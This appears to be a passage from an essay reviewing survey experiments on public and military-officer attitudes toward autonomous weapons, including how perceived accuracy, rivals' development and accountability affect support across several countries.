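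Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether public opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context. He gave people different descriptions of the weapons, covering military effectiveness and the protection of American troops, and compared their answers with those of people given no such description. Some people read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and others read that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

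Carpenter objected that the experiment encouraged people to think about usefulness and ignore morality. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she argued that it measured when people abandon their moral concerns. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only whether context changed people's answers. Her criticism is strong against using the experiment to show that people have no moral objection. It matters less for testing whether restraint would survive a military disadvantage, since any such experiment has to mention the disadvantage.

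The 2016 experiment was also limited by its convenience sample, which did not represent the American population, and by the lack of any case in which the autonomous weapon was clearly worse. Horowitz suspected that such a case would increase opposition. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on one of his lectures, quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology. It also says that a cost-benefit framing raised support even among people told that the weapons were less effective than human forces. The 2016 experiment, as he described it, could not have produced that finding, so he may have been discussing later work.

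A more recent survey of 2,500 Americans, reported in *AI on the Battlefield?*, supports the point about rivals. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals were already developing them. Learning that allies were developing them had the same effect, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. Some people apparently want their country to keep up and also want an agreement that would make keeping up unnecessary, which is reasonable in both games above.

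*Algorithmic Aversion?* measured how much accuracy matters. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target, or one whose software would choose it. The researchers varied what they told people about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

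| What people read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The 7 percent figure is published, and the others are approximations from the published odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone roughly doubled in the group told that the risks were equal, and rose about tenfold again in the group told that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier. The further increase in the last row was too small to rule out chance. So most people changed their choice for a modest improvement in safety, but about a third still preferred the human pilot when the software was much safer.

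In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Promising to hold officers accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to people's choices. This counts against Kendall's position if he hopes that accountability will make autonomous weapons acceptable to the public.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but this is poor evidence for Work's claim about authoritarian governments,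 because he was describing what leaders want. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that many Americans hold moral convictions about these weapons, but some people's views depend on results, especially whether civilians are safer.

### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, which polled 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. People rated six military uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey did not mention any military disadvantage.

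The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and people might well have given a lower rating to a drone searching enemy territory. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was associated with lower support for this use, but belief in AI's general benefits was more than four times as strong a predictor of support.

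Jungherr and colleagues did not tell respondents that a rival had such weapons, but some of their results bear on the question. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that other countries would have it, though the survey can't show whether that is the reason. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were also slightly more supportive. On a scale of 1 to 7, a person with the least trust in Russia would score only about 0.3 points higher than one with the most. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose armies are fighting with these weapons now.

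Officers' views may matter more than the public's, since officers write the orders and have to trust the weapons. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which changes several features of an imaginary system at once to estimate how much each one matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes his tests of nine features of AI-enhanced military technology, including its use, its results and the oversight over it. This method could estimate how much better a system's results must be before officers accept less human oversight. But he asked about officers' willingness to work with such systems, and an officer might be willing to do so and still want a drone to fly home when its link is jammed.

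None of these experiments appears to have asked people about a lost link. *Algorithmic Aversion?* lists less reliance on communication links among the possible advantages of autonomous weapons, but in its scenario the piloted drone worked, so people who chose the human pilot did not have to give up the attack. If the drone had been jammed, they would have had to choose between an attack by the software and no attack, and a person who rejected the software when a pilot was available might accept it then.
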